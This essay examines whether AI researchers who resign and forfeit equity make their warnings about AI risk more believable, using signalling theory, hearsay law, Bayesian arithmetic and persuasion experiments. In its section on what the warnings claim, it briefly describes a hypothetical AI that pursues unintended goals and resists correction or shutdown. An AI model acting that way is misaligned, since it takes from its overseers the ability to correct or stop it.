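# Do costly resignations make AI risk warnings more believable? Departing researchers and testimony against self-interest

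## Who left, what they gave up, and the two questions this raises

Since 2023, several researchers have left leading AI companies and publicly warned that AI could escape human control or kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement. His refusal put at risk shares that he estimated made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his first shares there would have vested, but he kept shares in OpenAI, a direct rival.

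From here on, "departing researchers" means technical or policy employees who leave an AI company and warn publicly about its conduct or about AI risk, as both men did. News coverage tends to treat the money they give up as part of the warning. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that the lost equity "raises the stakes" of Coxon's resignation. To judge whether it should, readers need to know what a person in his position gives up, which depends on rules about pay.

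### Why leaving has a price

AI companies pay their researchers partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. The two usual forms are the restricted stock unit, a promise to give the employee a share later, and the option, a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. Employees earn this equity by staying, a process called vesting, and they lose any unvested equity when they leave.

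*Restricted stock units (RSU)*, a guide from Carta, which sells software for managing share ownership, describes the common vesting schedule as four years with a one-year "cliff". Nothing vests for the first twelve months, then a quarter of the grant vests at once, and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly steps. With a $4 million grant, an employee who quits after eleven months gets nothing, while one who stays another month gets $1 million. If the rest vests monthly, each further month adds about $83,000. Someone who leaves after two years keeps $2 million and forfeits $2 million. Companies use this schedule to discourage employees from leaving for any reason.

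AI companies have changed the length of the cliff quickly because they compete for the same few people. Twelve months was the industry standard. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported that OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would drop it altogether, and that Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change. OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity arrived. The change also means that a recruit who now quits OpenAI over safety after four months can keep some shares. Coxon had also worked for four months, as Mills reported, but he received no shares because Anthropic had a six-month cliff. Two people who resign over the same convictions could therefore give up quite different amounts of equity.

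Departing employees can give up very large sums. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, its 5,300 employees held equity worth about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*. At least 400 early hires stood to have $100 million or more. But the average is a poor guide to what any one person would lose by leaving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) traced the total to about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units in the company's prospectus, all valued at $83. That total is before tax and before option holders pay for their shares, and the average combines early staff with recent hires. A researcher who leaves after four months forfeits a new hire's grant, which may be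 far from $44 million in either direction.

Vested equity is not cash either, because employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. Even after Anthropic's listing, its non-founder staff could sell only 10 per cent of their stock on the first day, with another 35 per cent to follow after the company's 2026 earnings. Fortune (2026) spoke to a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company and was worried about OpenAI shares he had earned but could not yet sell, which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. People in that position still benefit if their old employer does well, and it may still have leverage over them.

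OpenAI used that hold in its exit paperwork, which included a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which covers only secret information, it forbids criticism even when no secrets are revealed. Employers often offer departing staff extra money for signing one, but OpenAI's version put at stake equity that the employee had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, had seen the document. She reported that it barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

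OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). On that account, Kokotajlo risked his vested shares rather than forfeiting them. But he had to decide without knowing how the company would behave, so the threat as it looked in April 2024 matters more in judging his motives than what OpenAI did afterwards.

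The expected equity loss from leaving is U + pV, where U is the value of the unvested equity, V is the value of the vested equity, and p is the chance that the company cancels the vested equity or blocks its sale. Almost everyone who resigns loses some unvested equity. Kokotajlo's case was unusual because p was well above zero and V was most of what his family owned. Coxon had no vested Anthropic shares, so his equity loss was just U. The formula leaves out lost salary, career prospects and friendships, which are harder to put a figure on.

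### The main departures

The best-known departures since 2023 vary a good deal in what they cost.

| Date | Name | Employer | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Job, near the end of a long career |
| February 2024 | William Saunders | OpenAI | Job; vested equity exposed to the exit terms |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Job; vested equity put at risk by refusing to sign |
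| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | None chosen: OpenAI dismissed him |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Job; joined Anthropic the same month |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Job |
| January 2025 (announced) | Steven Adler | OpenAI | Job |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Job |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Job |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Job; all Anthropic equity, none of it vested; kept OpenAI equity |
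| October 2026 | Three researchers | OpenAI | None chosen: OpenAI ended their employment |

The two February 2026 resignations came within days of each other, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) treated that week's departures as a single wave. The October 2026 entry is a borderline case. OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A loss that an employer imposes may be as painful as one a person chooses, but it does not show what the person was willing to give up. The same applies to Aschenbrenner's departure.

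For most of the others, the size of the financial loss is not public. Mills wrote that earlier leavers had gone after years of work and "presumably" after their stock had vested. That is a reasonable guess, but companies do not publish individual employees' vesting records. Anyone who has stayed for several years is also likely to have received newer grants that are still vesting, and so may give up some stock by leaving.

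Other people left too. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within a few months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Most of them are not well known. Some may have had no complaint, and others may have signed agreements not to voice theirs. Saunders at first answered "no comment" when people asked why he had quit. While non-disparagement agreements are in force, outsiders cannot infer much from silence, and the people who do speak are a selected group.

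### What the warnings claim, and who can check them

The central claim is that people could lose control of AI. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most kinds of work, including designing better AI. Nobody has a reliable method for making such a system pursue the goals its developers intend. If its goals differ from theirs and it is capable enough to resist correction or shutdown, the possible outcomes range from humanity surviving without power over its own future to everyone dying.

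Departing researchers often express this belief in strong language. Coxon accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", in a post covered in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Some researchers who have not quit share the belief. Evan Hubinger, who was still leading research at Anthropic on aligning AI with human intentions, responded that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan also cited, the typical answer was 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

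Other warnings are about a company's conduct, such as neglecting safety work, cutting corners under competitive pressure or silencing former staff. Documents can settle these claims. Once Piper had read OpenAI's exit agreement and Altman had acknowledged the clause, nobody needed to take a former employee's word for it. No document can settle whether AI will kill everyone in the 2030s. An insider's access helps a great deal with claims about conduct but less with this forecast, because insiders also have to reason from what today's systems do.

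In practice, outsiders can check little of either kind. Companies hold nearly all the relevant facts, including how unreleased models behave in internal tests, what went wrong in an incident and how much computing power the safety teams receive. Writing about the October 2026 dismissals in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) observed that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Resigning does not free a researcher to publish the evidence. Kokotajlo refused the exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality he had promised OpenAI when he joined. So the public often gets a former employee's conclusion without the grounds for it, and has to judge the speaker instead.

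### Judging the speaker

Source credibility is psychologists' term for how believable an audience finds a speaker. Since the work of Carl Hovland's group at Yale in the early 1950s, they have usually divided it into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is the audience's sense that the speaker is in a position to know the truth. Trustworthiness is its sense that the speaker will say what he or she believes is true. Both are impressions, and either can be mistaken. For example, an audience may credit a physicist with expertise in economics, or distrust an honest salesman.

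A departing researcher's expertise comes from the job, and resigning or giving up shares doesn't add to it. Coxon's came from three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. If anything, a researcher's knowledge of a fast-moving company starts to go out of date once they leave.

The sacrifice can affect a researcher's trustworthiness. Listeners have reason to discount what AI company employees say about AI, since the employees own part of the company. This applies to warnings as well as reassurance, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and powerful products attract investors. Coxon told readers that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. A critic could reply that he still owned part of OpenAI, or that a resignation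 millions of people read about has its own rewards.

This raises two questions: what a sacrifice *should* lead a careful observer to believe, and what it *does* lead real audiences to believe. Answering the first means working out who would be willing to make such a sacrifice, and whether people who did not believe the warning might make it too. Answering the second takes experiments and polls. The answers may differ. An audience might be unmoved by a loss that should impress it, or never hear of the loss. It might also be so moved that it accepts claims the loss has no bearing on, or decide that anyone who gives up a fortune must be a fanatic.

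Both questions require distinguishing sincerity, which is whether the speaker believes the claim, from accuracy, which is whether the claim is true. People often confuse the two, perhaps because a sincere witness to a simple everyday event is usually right about it. Sincerity is a much weaker sign of accuracy in forecasts. Some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their property before 22 October 1844, the day they expected Christ to return. They were almost certainly sincere, but their prediction was wrong. An insincere claim can also be accurate. A company spokesman may privately think a product is dangerous, say on instruction that it is safe, and turn out to be right.

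Giving up money to leave is direct evidence only of a researcher's sincerity. It supports the accuracy of a warning only if people with the researcher's training and access tend to be right when they hold a belief this strongly. That has to be shown separately, and the evidence may be good for one claim in a resignation letter and thin for another. After Coxon's post, security experts who spoke to Hall (2026) for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argued that the incidents already on record justified tighter oversight but not panic. A reader can agree with them without doubting that Coxon meant what he wrote.

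## What a costly departure can tell an observer in theory

Anyone can say that AI might kill everyone, whether or not they believe it. Economists call such statements "cheap talk" because they are no harder for a liar to make than for an honest person. A costly signal is an act that informs observers because it is easier for people who have the claimed belief or quality than for people who lack it. In the theory, how much harder the loss from resigning would be for a pretender than for a believer matters more than the size of the loss, which press coverage tends to dwell on.

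### Spence's model

The standard account comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which imagines an employer who can see how much education applicants have but can't see how productive they are before hiring them. In his example, low-productivity workers are worth 1 to the employer and high-productivity workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs a low-productivity worker 1 and a high-productivity worker ½, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

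Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Education short of y* or beyond it earns nothing extra, so each applicant chooses between y* units and none. Low-productivity workers choose none if 1 > 2 − y*, or y* > 1. High-productivity workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, or y* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, whereas everyone would meet a lower requirement and nobody would meet a higher one.

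If education cost both groups the same, no education requirement would separate them. Spence's critical assumption was therefore that the signal costs less for people with the quality the employer wants. He also showed that this assumption is not enough. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not separate the groups, and three would cost even the productive workers more than they gained. Resignation has the same drawback because a mildly worried researcher cannot partly resign.

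### A worked example with shares

Suppose a researcher would lose unvested shares worth $2 million if she quit. An AI catastrophe would make the shares worthless, but otherwise they would keep their value. If she thinks the probability of catastrophe is 70 per cent, their expected value to her is 0.3 × $2 million, or $0.6 million. For a colleague who thinks the probability is 5 per cent, the same shares have an expected value of $1.9 million.

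Either of them could quit publicly and gain from it, through attention, a book contract or a better job. If that private benefit is worth between $0.6 million and $1.9 million, the believer quits and the colleague, who would only be pretending, stays. If it is smaller, neither quits, and if it is larger, both might, so an observer can no longer tell them apart. A $2 million loss is therefore good evidence of sincerity if the researcher stood to gain only a few interviews, and poor evidence if she could expect $20 million from investors in a new company.

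By her own estimate, the believer gives up less than a third of what the pretender would. This difference is why an observer can learn from her departure, though it may also make her sacrifice look less heroic.

The example depends on when the money arrives. If the researcher could sell half her shares before any catastrophe, her whole holding would be worth $1.3 million to the believer and $1.95 million to the pretender, and the range of benefits for which only the believer would quit would shrink by half. The example also requires the private benefit of quitting to come before any catastrophe. If a catastrophe would wipe out the fame and the new salary as well, the believer discounts them by the same 70 per cent as the shares, and she has no more reason to quit than the pretender.

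Strictly, quitting shows only that a person expects little from the shares, and fear of catastrophe is just one possible reason. Someone who puts 5 per cent on catastrophe and another 65 per cent on an ordinary market crash that leaves the company worthless also values the shares at $0.6 million. Spence made a similar point about education, which can be a useful signal for some jobs and useless for others because its cost may be related to one ability and not another.

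In Spence's model, an employer learns how productive people are after hiring them and corrects any mistaken belief about education. The public can't yet check whether people who resign over the risk of extinction are right about it, so audiences may over-rate or under-rate such resignations for years. Spence also described stable situations in which everyone invests in a signal that conveys nothing. If audiences came to ignore every critic who still owned shares, sincere and merely ambitious critics could both give up their shares to get a hearing, and audiences could no longer use that sacrifice to tell them apart.

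### Motives, sunk costs and tied hands

The psychologist Harold Kelley described similar reasoning in the early 1970s, in his work on how people explain one another's behaviour. His discounting principle holds that people give less weight to one possible cause of an act when another cause could also have produced it. When an employee praises their company, their salary could explain the praise, so listeners learn little about the employee's opinion. His augmentation principle holds that when people act despite a cost or risk, observers infer a stronger motive. Later psychologists used the term "credibility-enhancing display" for an action that would be costly to someone who did not hold the belief they profess.

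Jan Leike's new job at Anthropic could by itself explain why he left OpenAI, so his exit is weaker evidence of fear than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. But the job offer is not evidence that Leike was unworried, because people can be frightened and have a good offer at the same time.

Scholars of international relations study a similar problem, because governments have reasons to exaggerate how far they will go. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to be believed. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters at home will punish them for abandoning. The idea of tied hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible this way (Reiter,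 2025, *Introduction*). Scholars often confused signalling with commitment before Fearon separated them, according to *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010).

Forfeited shares are a sunk cost, because the researcher loses them on leaving whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. A public forecast with a date attached ties the speaker's hands, because the speaker will look foolish if the date passes without the predicted event. That gives the speaker a reason to check the claim before making it, which a sunk cost does not. This reason is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because the speaker can move the date if the forecast is wrong, and nobody will be left to give the speaker credit if it is right.

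A non-disparagement agreement ties hands in the other direction, by committing the signer to silence. Kokotajlo gave up money, or at least risked it, to stay free to speak, so his sacrifice is evidence of how much he wanted to be able to speak as well as how much he wanted to leave. Coxon would have forfeited the same Anthropic shares if he had left without a word, so his loss is evidence only of how much he wanted to leave.

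### Advice from a biased adviser

*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) describes the political scientist Randall Calvert's 1985 argument that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a decision maker to harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. This is a reason not to ignore what people with AI shares say about AI.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's work with a simple model. A project's merit, m, is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. An adviser knows m, but the policy maker does not. The adviser also has a leaning, a, which is positive if he favours such projects anyway, and he recommends the project whenever a + m is above zero. If he advises against it, the policy maker can conclude that m is below −a and is on average −(1 + a)/2.

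If a neutral adviser (a = 0) opposes a project, its expected merit is −0.5. If an enthusiast with a leaning of 0.6 opposes it, the expected merit is −0.8, because he would have backed any project with merit above −0.6. If a habitual opponent with a leaning of −0.6 opposes it, the expected merit is only −0.2, and a policy maker who was fairly keen to begin with will go ahead anyway.

However, the enthusiast says no only one time in five. The rest of the time he says yes, and the policy maker learns little. Letterie and Swank found that if she can choose her adviser, she does best with one who shares her own leaning. The public has less choice on AI, because nearly all the people who know most about unreleased systems work for the companies that build them. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) analysed a leader in roughly this position, who chooses between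 a politically aligned but less informed adviser and a better informed but more biased one. They found that the leader's best choice can reverse as the bias grows.

Calvert's argument implies that a researcher's decision to leave and forfeit shares is evidence, but that later warnings add little to it. An employee with shares has a financial reason to reassure people, so a warning from that employee is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that would harm the speaker or help the speaker's opponents if it were believed. Researchers who have left and forfeited their shares no longer have that reason, so their later warnings don't go against it. By this reasoning, Evan Hubinger, who gave his warning while still working at Anthropic, was speaking more directly against his interest than someone who had already quit, unless such warnings attract investors.

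People can also lean toward a view for reasons other than money. Some go into AI safety because they already fear AI, so their alarm is predictable, like an objection from a habitual opponent. The same alarm from an engineer who joined to build the product is more surprising and should count for more.

### The legal version

American courts rely on a similar inference. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception for statements against interest. Such a statement must be so damaging to the speaker's finances, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

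In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the self-incriminating parts of a statement lend no support to the rest of it. Police had caught Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in a rental car, and he told a drug agent that he was carrying it for Fredel Williamson. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the judge let the agent repeat the whole story. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that even people who are not especially honest seldom incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying, but she wrote, "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Harris had a motive to blame someone else, since minor figures who help to catch their bosses often get shorter sentences, and he had already admitted that parts of his first account were false.

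The justices disagreed about how strict to be. O'Connor wanted the lower court to examine each remark separately. Four justices would have excluded everything Harris said, because he had mixed the damaging parts too closely with the self-serving ones. Three preferred a broader reading that could admit some of what he said around the damaging remarks.

A resignation letter should be read with the same care. A researcher damages herself if she writes that she helped build something dangerous and should have stopped sooner. But a claim that her former managers are reckless damages them, and she may benefit from it if she owns shares in a rival, as Coxon did.

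The federal exception applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, and it sometimes also requires corroboration. New Jersey Courts describe a state rule that doesn't require the speaker to be unavailable and also counts harm to a speaker's "social interest", which might cover a researcher's lost friendships. Under the federal rule, if the speaker can appear, lawyers have to cross-examine them instead. Most departing researchers are available, and a journalist or a legislator can ask them what they saw, though confidentiality may limit the answers.

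Lawyers also treat conduct as evidence of belief. In an old example, a ship's captain inspects a vessel and then sails in it with his family. This shows that he thought it seaworthy, but he may have missed rot in the hull. The advisory committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) make the same distinction between sincerity and accuracy. When people act on a belief without meaning to communicate it, the committee wrote, questions about their sincerity virtually disappear, but their perception and memory remain untested. The committee thought the remaining risk small enough to admit such evidence. By that standard, a researcher who leaves quietly provides better evidence of sincerity than one who announces the reason to millions of people, although very few people will hear about the quiet departure.

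### From sincerity to accuracy

Bayes' rule shows how much an observer can learn about whether a claim is true from the speaker's sincerity alone. The observer starts with the odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The result is the revised odds.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that researchers with inside access are three times as likely to become sincerely alarmed when the danger is real as when it is not. If the observer then becomes certain that a given researcher is sincerely alarmed, the odds rise to 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance.

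Once an observer is certain that a departing researcher is sincere, a sacrifice of $200 million provides no more evidence about AI than a sacrifice of $2 million. The larger loss may show stronger conviction, but that helps the observer only if strongly convinced researchers are right more often than mildly convinced ones.

Still, the sacrifice makes a warning more believable. Suppose 30 per cent of researchers would be sincerely alarmed if the danger were real and 10 per cent if it were not, and another 20 per cent would fake alarm for publicity in either case. If warning requires no sacrifice, 50 per cent of researchers will warn if the danger is real and 30 per cent if it is not. Hearing a warning then raises the observer's belief in the danger from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent. If warning requires a sacrifice that deters all the fakers but none of the sincere researchers, hearing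 one raises that belief to 25 per cent.

The rest of the calculation depends on the ratio of three, which means that researchers are three times as likely to sincerely believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. The size of the sacrifice does not help to estimate this ratio. For a claim about conduct, it may be very high, because people with a contract in front of them rarely believe, sincerely but wrongly, that it threatens their shares. A ratio of 50 would raise an observer's belief from 10 per cent to 85 per cent. For a forecast about the 2030s, the ratio may be close to one if researchers mostly become alarmed through temperament, friends or arguments that anyone can read, and a ratio of exactly one would leave the observer's belief at 10 per cent.

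Psychologists distinguish two reasons an audience may distrust a speaker. It suspects reporting bias when it thinks the speaker knows the truth but will not say it, and knowledge bias when it thinks the speaker's background has given them a one-sided view. Giving up shares is good evidence against reporting bias but does not address knowledge bias. Two readers can therefore agree that a researcher was sincere and still reasonably disagree about AI, if one thinks that people inside the labs see important evidence and the other thinks they are mainly exposed to one another's views.

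### One exit among thousands

These calculations assume that the observer is following one researcher chosen in advance. News readers instead hear about whoever quits, out of the thousands of people AI companies employ.

Suppose each of a company's 3,000 employees has a 0.1 per cent chance of quitting in protest in a given year. The chance of at least one protest exit is then about 95 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If a real danger would double each person's chance of quitting, because some of them would see signs of it, the chance of at least one exit would rise to 99.8 per cent. An observer who learns only that somebody quit has learned almost nothing about the danger, since an exit was very likely either way. A 10 per cent belief in the danger should rise to 10.4 per cent. If the observer had picked out one employee in advance and that person had then quit, it should rise to 18 per cent.

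The number of exits is more informative. The company should average three a year if there is no danger and six if there is.

| Protest exits in the year | Belief in the danger, starting from 10 per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent |
| 3 | 4 per cent |
| 4 | 8 per cent |
| 5 | 15 per cent |
| 6 | 26 per cent |
| 8 | 59 per cent |

An observer who knows that there was exactly one exit should become less worried, because a real danger would probably have produced more.

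In practice, nobody knows the normal rate of protest exits, which makes the count hard to interpret. Larger companies will have more of them. At a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a company with 5,300 staff, as Anthropic had when it listed, would average about five a year even if there were no danger. The table also treats each decision as independent. If one resignation prompts several friends to follow, eight exits may provide little more information than one. When a company stops making leavers sign non-disparagement agreements, public protests may become more common even if nothing about its AI has changed.

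### The staff who stay

If a resignation should make an observer more worried, a decision to stay should make the observer less worried. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the general rule with car advertisements. Viewers are biased if they expect an ad to raise their opinion of a car on average, because they should already have adjusted their opinion. They can reasonably think better of a car because its maker chose to show them an ad, but only if they would have thought worse of it otherwise.

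In the example of the 3,000 staff, one employee's decision to stay lowers a 10 per cent belief in the danger only to 9.99 per cent, but if all 3,000 stayed, the belief should fall to about half of one per cent. This is a serious argument for calm, since most of the people with the best access to the evidence have stayed.

The usual reply is that alarmed people also stay, either for the money or because they want to work on safety. Suppose that a tenth of the staff are alarmed and that one in a hundred of those quits each year, which gives the same 0.1 per cent rate overall. Learning that an employee has stayed then lowers the chance that she is alarmed only from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. Even someone who puts a 70 per cent chance on catastrophe would value $44 million in unvested shares at $13.2 million, and few people gain that much by resigning. Hubinger is alarmed and stayed, and outsiders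 know he is alarmed only because he said so.

The reply also weakens the case for treating resignations as strong evidence. If alarmed people mostly stay, those who leave differ from their colleagues in some way other than alarm. They may have less money at stake, get on worse with their managers, or have different views on whether safety work inside a company does any good. An anonymous survey of a lab's whole staff would avoid much of this problem, because it would include alarmed people who never resign and offer no public reward for sounding afraid.

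## Laboratory experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest

By the reasoning above, a careful observer finds a claim more believable when it would harm the speaker. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have tested whether ordinary people do too. They mostly do, at least when the speaker is a character described in a booklet. Experimenters disagree more about whether people who hear an unexpected argument then examine it closely or simply accept it.

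### The criminal and the prosecutor

In the best-known experiment, by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, which were clearly in his interest. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. His expertise was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

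The textbook chapter *Being Human. Chapter 8*, in Rozenberg Quarterly, still uses the criminal's story as an example of people trusting a speaker who has nothing to gain. A retired judge with no stake either way would also have nothing to gain, but the criminal had something to lose. Audiences may reward a speaker for arguing against his interest, or they may just not penalise him as they would a speaker who argued for his own interest. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison with a neutral speaker.

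Koeske and Crano (1968) studied expected and unexpected pairings of speakers and statements in *The effect of congruous and incongruous source-statement combinations upon the judged credibility*. They included a neutral speaker, about whom readers had no expectations. Wood (1978) reports their main result in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, a master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts. A speaker who said what people expected was slightly less credible than the neutral speaker but just as persuasive.

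If resigning only removes the credibility penalty for having a stake in the company, a former employee ends up about as believable as an academic who never owned shares. The former employee ends up more believable if audiences also give extra credit for speaking against one's interest.

Wood listed nine studies from 1942 to 1976 in which speakers took positions that did not fit their character or situation. Audiences generally rated those speakers as more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and moved further towards their views. She also named two studies that did not find all the predicted effects, one of them Koeske and Crano's. She explained this by saying that few researchers had checked what their participants expected the speaker to say. Participants with no expectation would not see the speaker's position as violating one.

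### Reporting bias and knowledge bias

Alice Eagly, who supervised Wood's thesis, developed the most detailed account of why unexpected positions persuade. She, Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested it in an experiment published in 1978. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of its waste. The company could make major changes at once and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk permanently polluting the river. The researchers worded this background so that participants started with no preference. Participants then read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the environmental side.

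Only the information about the lawyer and his listeners varied. Some participants learned that he had previously been connected with either industry or environmental interests. Either background could make him seem one-sided (knowledge bias). Others learned that he was speaking either to company workers or to environmentalists and people whose businesses depended on tourism. A friendly audience could make him seem to be telling listeners what they wanted to hear (reporting bias).

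| Suspicion | Speech was expected from | Judgement of that speaker | Speech was unexpected from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge bias | A lawyer with an environmental background | Sincere, but with a distorted view; less persuasive | A lawyer with an industry background |
| Reporting bias | A lawyer addressing environmentalists | Insincere; less persuasive | A lawyer addressing company workers |

In Eagly's model, audiences reach these judgements in four steps:

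1. Before the message, they use what they know about the speaker and the setting to predict what the speaker will say.
2. After it, they ask why the speaker said it. If the prediction came true, the speaker's background or audience is explanation enough, and the facts may have had nothing to do with it. If the prediction failed, they conclude that the facts must have been strong enough to overcome the pressure, which is Kelley's augmentation principle applied to persuasion.
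3. They decide how biased the speaker is.
4. Their own opinion moves, or does not, depending largely on that judgement.

Participants thought the lawyer with an environmental past was sincere but doubted that he was right. When a speaker seemed free of the bias they had expected, though, they treated his position as a good description of the world. This is reasoning by elimination, and it works only if people have considered every possible cause of his position. An industry lawyer might back the environmentalists because he has quarrelled with his old clients or misread the evidence. The booklet gave participants no reason to think of such causes, but newspaper readers can think of several when an AI researcher resigns, and the researcher's former employer may suggest more.

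Audiences in the pollution experiment judged the environmental lawyer sincere but one-sided. They would probably have judged a researcher who already feared AI before going into AI safety in much the same way. A larger sacrifice by the researcher would not have changed that judgement.

### Where the effect weakens

For her thesis, Wood recruited 487 women studying psychology. She dropped 120 who had no opinion on her topic, assigned 288 to read a persuasive message and used the other 79 to check what people expected the speaker to say. The message was presented as transcripts of two interviews with "Jim H.", an invented student. In the first he strongly supported or strongly opposed unlimited freedom of speech. In the second he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, always taking the side the reader opposed. A control group learned nothing about his background.

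As intended, the 79 women rated the expected position as more likely than the unexpected one, at about 12 versus 4 on a 15-point scale. Women who read the unexpected position were more inclined to think that factual evidence had shaped it, and they rated Jim as less biased and more objective. All the women rated him about equally sincere, as the model predicts when the only suspicion is knowledge bias.

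Jim's effect on opinions was much less clear. Differences this large among the expected, unexpected and control groups would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if his background made no difference (F(2, 276) = 2.57). Wood argued for a one-tailed test, which brought the figure under the usual 5 per cent threshold. One sentence in her results reverses the direction of the effect, but she makes clear in her discussion that the unexpected speaker persuaded more. Neither version of Jim differed reliably from the control in persuasiveness, so the experiment can't show whether audiences discount expected speakers or give extra weight to unexpected ones.

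Wood's estimates of how strongly each step in the model predicted the next help explain why the effect faded. Among women who read the unexpected position, a rise of one standard deviation in the belief that facts had shaped it went with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in seeing Jim as unbiased. A rise of one standard deviation in seeing him as unbiased went with 0.40 standard deviations more opinion change. Multiplying the two gives about a tenth of a standard deviation of opinion change for each standard deviation of belief that facts had shaped the position. This may overstate the effect, because Wood measured these beliefs without manipulating them, and women who were already warming to Jim's view may have rated him more kindly.

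The thesis also tested whether strong wording makes a speaker less persuasive, which bears on warnings of extinction. Jim expressed his view mildly in half the transcripts ("I guess") and strongly in the other half ("I definitely think"). The strong version was as persuasive as the mild one, although Wood had expected readers to dismiss it as biased whatever Jim's background. Readers did rate the mild Jim as more objective. Wood cautioned that they had not thought the topic especially important, and that people who care about an issue may reject a wider range of opinions. Jim's opinion was also about campus rules, so the result may not hold for a claim that everyone may die.

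### Do people check the arguments of a speaker they trust?

If an audience has decided that a speaker is unbiased, it has less reason to examine the arguments. Wood's readers remembered fewer of Jim's points when he took the unexpected side than when they knew nothing about him. But in an earlier experiment, Eagly and Chaiken (1975) had found that audiences remembered most from the unexpected speaker. Wood suggested that the results differed because the earlier topics, venereal disease and graduates' job prospects, mattered more to students.

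Recall is a poor measure of scrutiny, since people can remember an argument they never weighed. Priester and Petty (1995) instead wrote a strong and a weak version of the same message and gave each participant one of them. People who think about the message should find the strong version much more convincing, while people who rely on their impression of the speaker should be about equally convinced by either. When a speaker took an unexpected position, participants trusted him more, and the gap in persuasiveness between the two versions shrank. It shrank mainly among people low in "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who enjoy it examined the arguments whether or not the speaker's position was unexpected.

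That result seemed to conflict with other research, in which surprise usually makes people think harder. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) proposed that the results differed because the speakers in the earlier studies of unexpected speakers had always gone against their own interest, so audiences could easily explain the surprise by assuming they were honest. If a speaker did something equally surprising that was harder to read as honesty, audiences might examine the arguments to work out why. Going against the interest of one's own group could have that effect, because it can look like either fairness or disloyalty.

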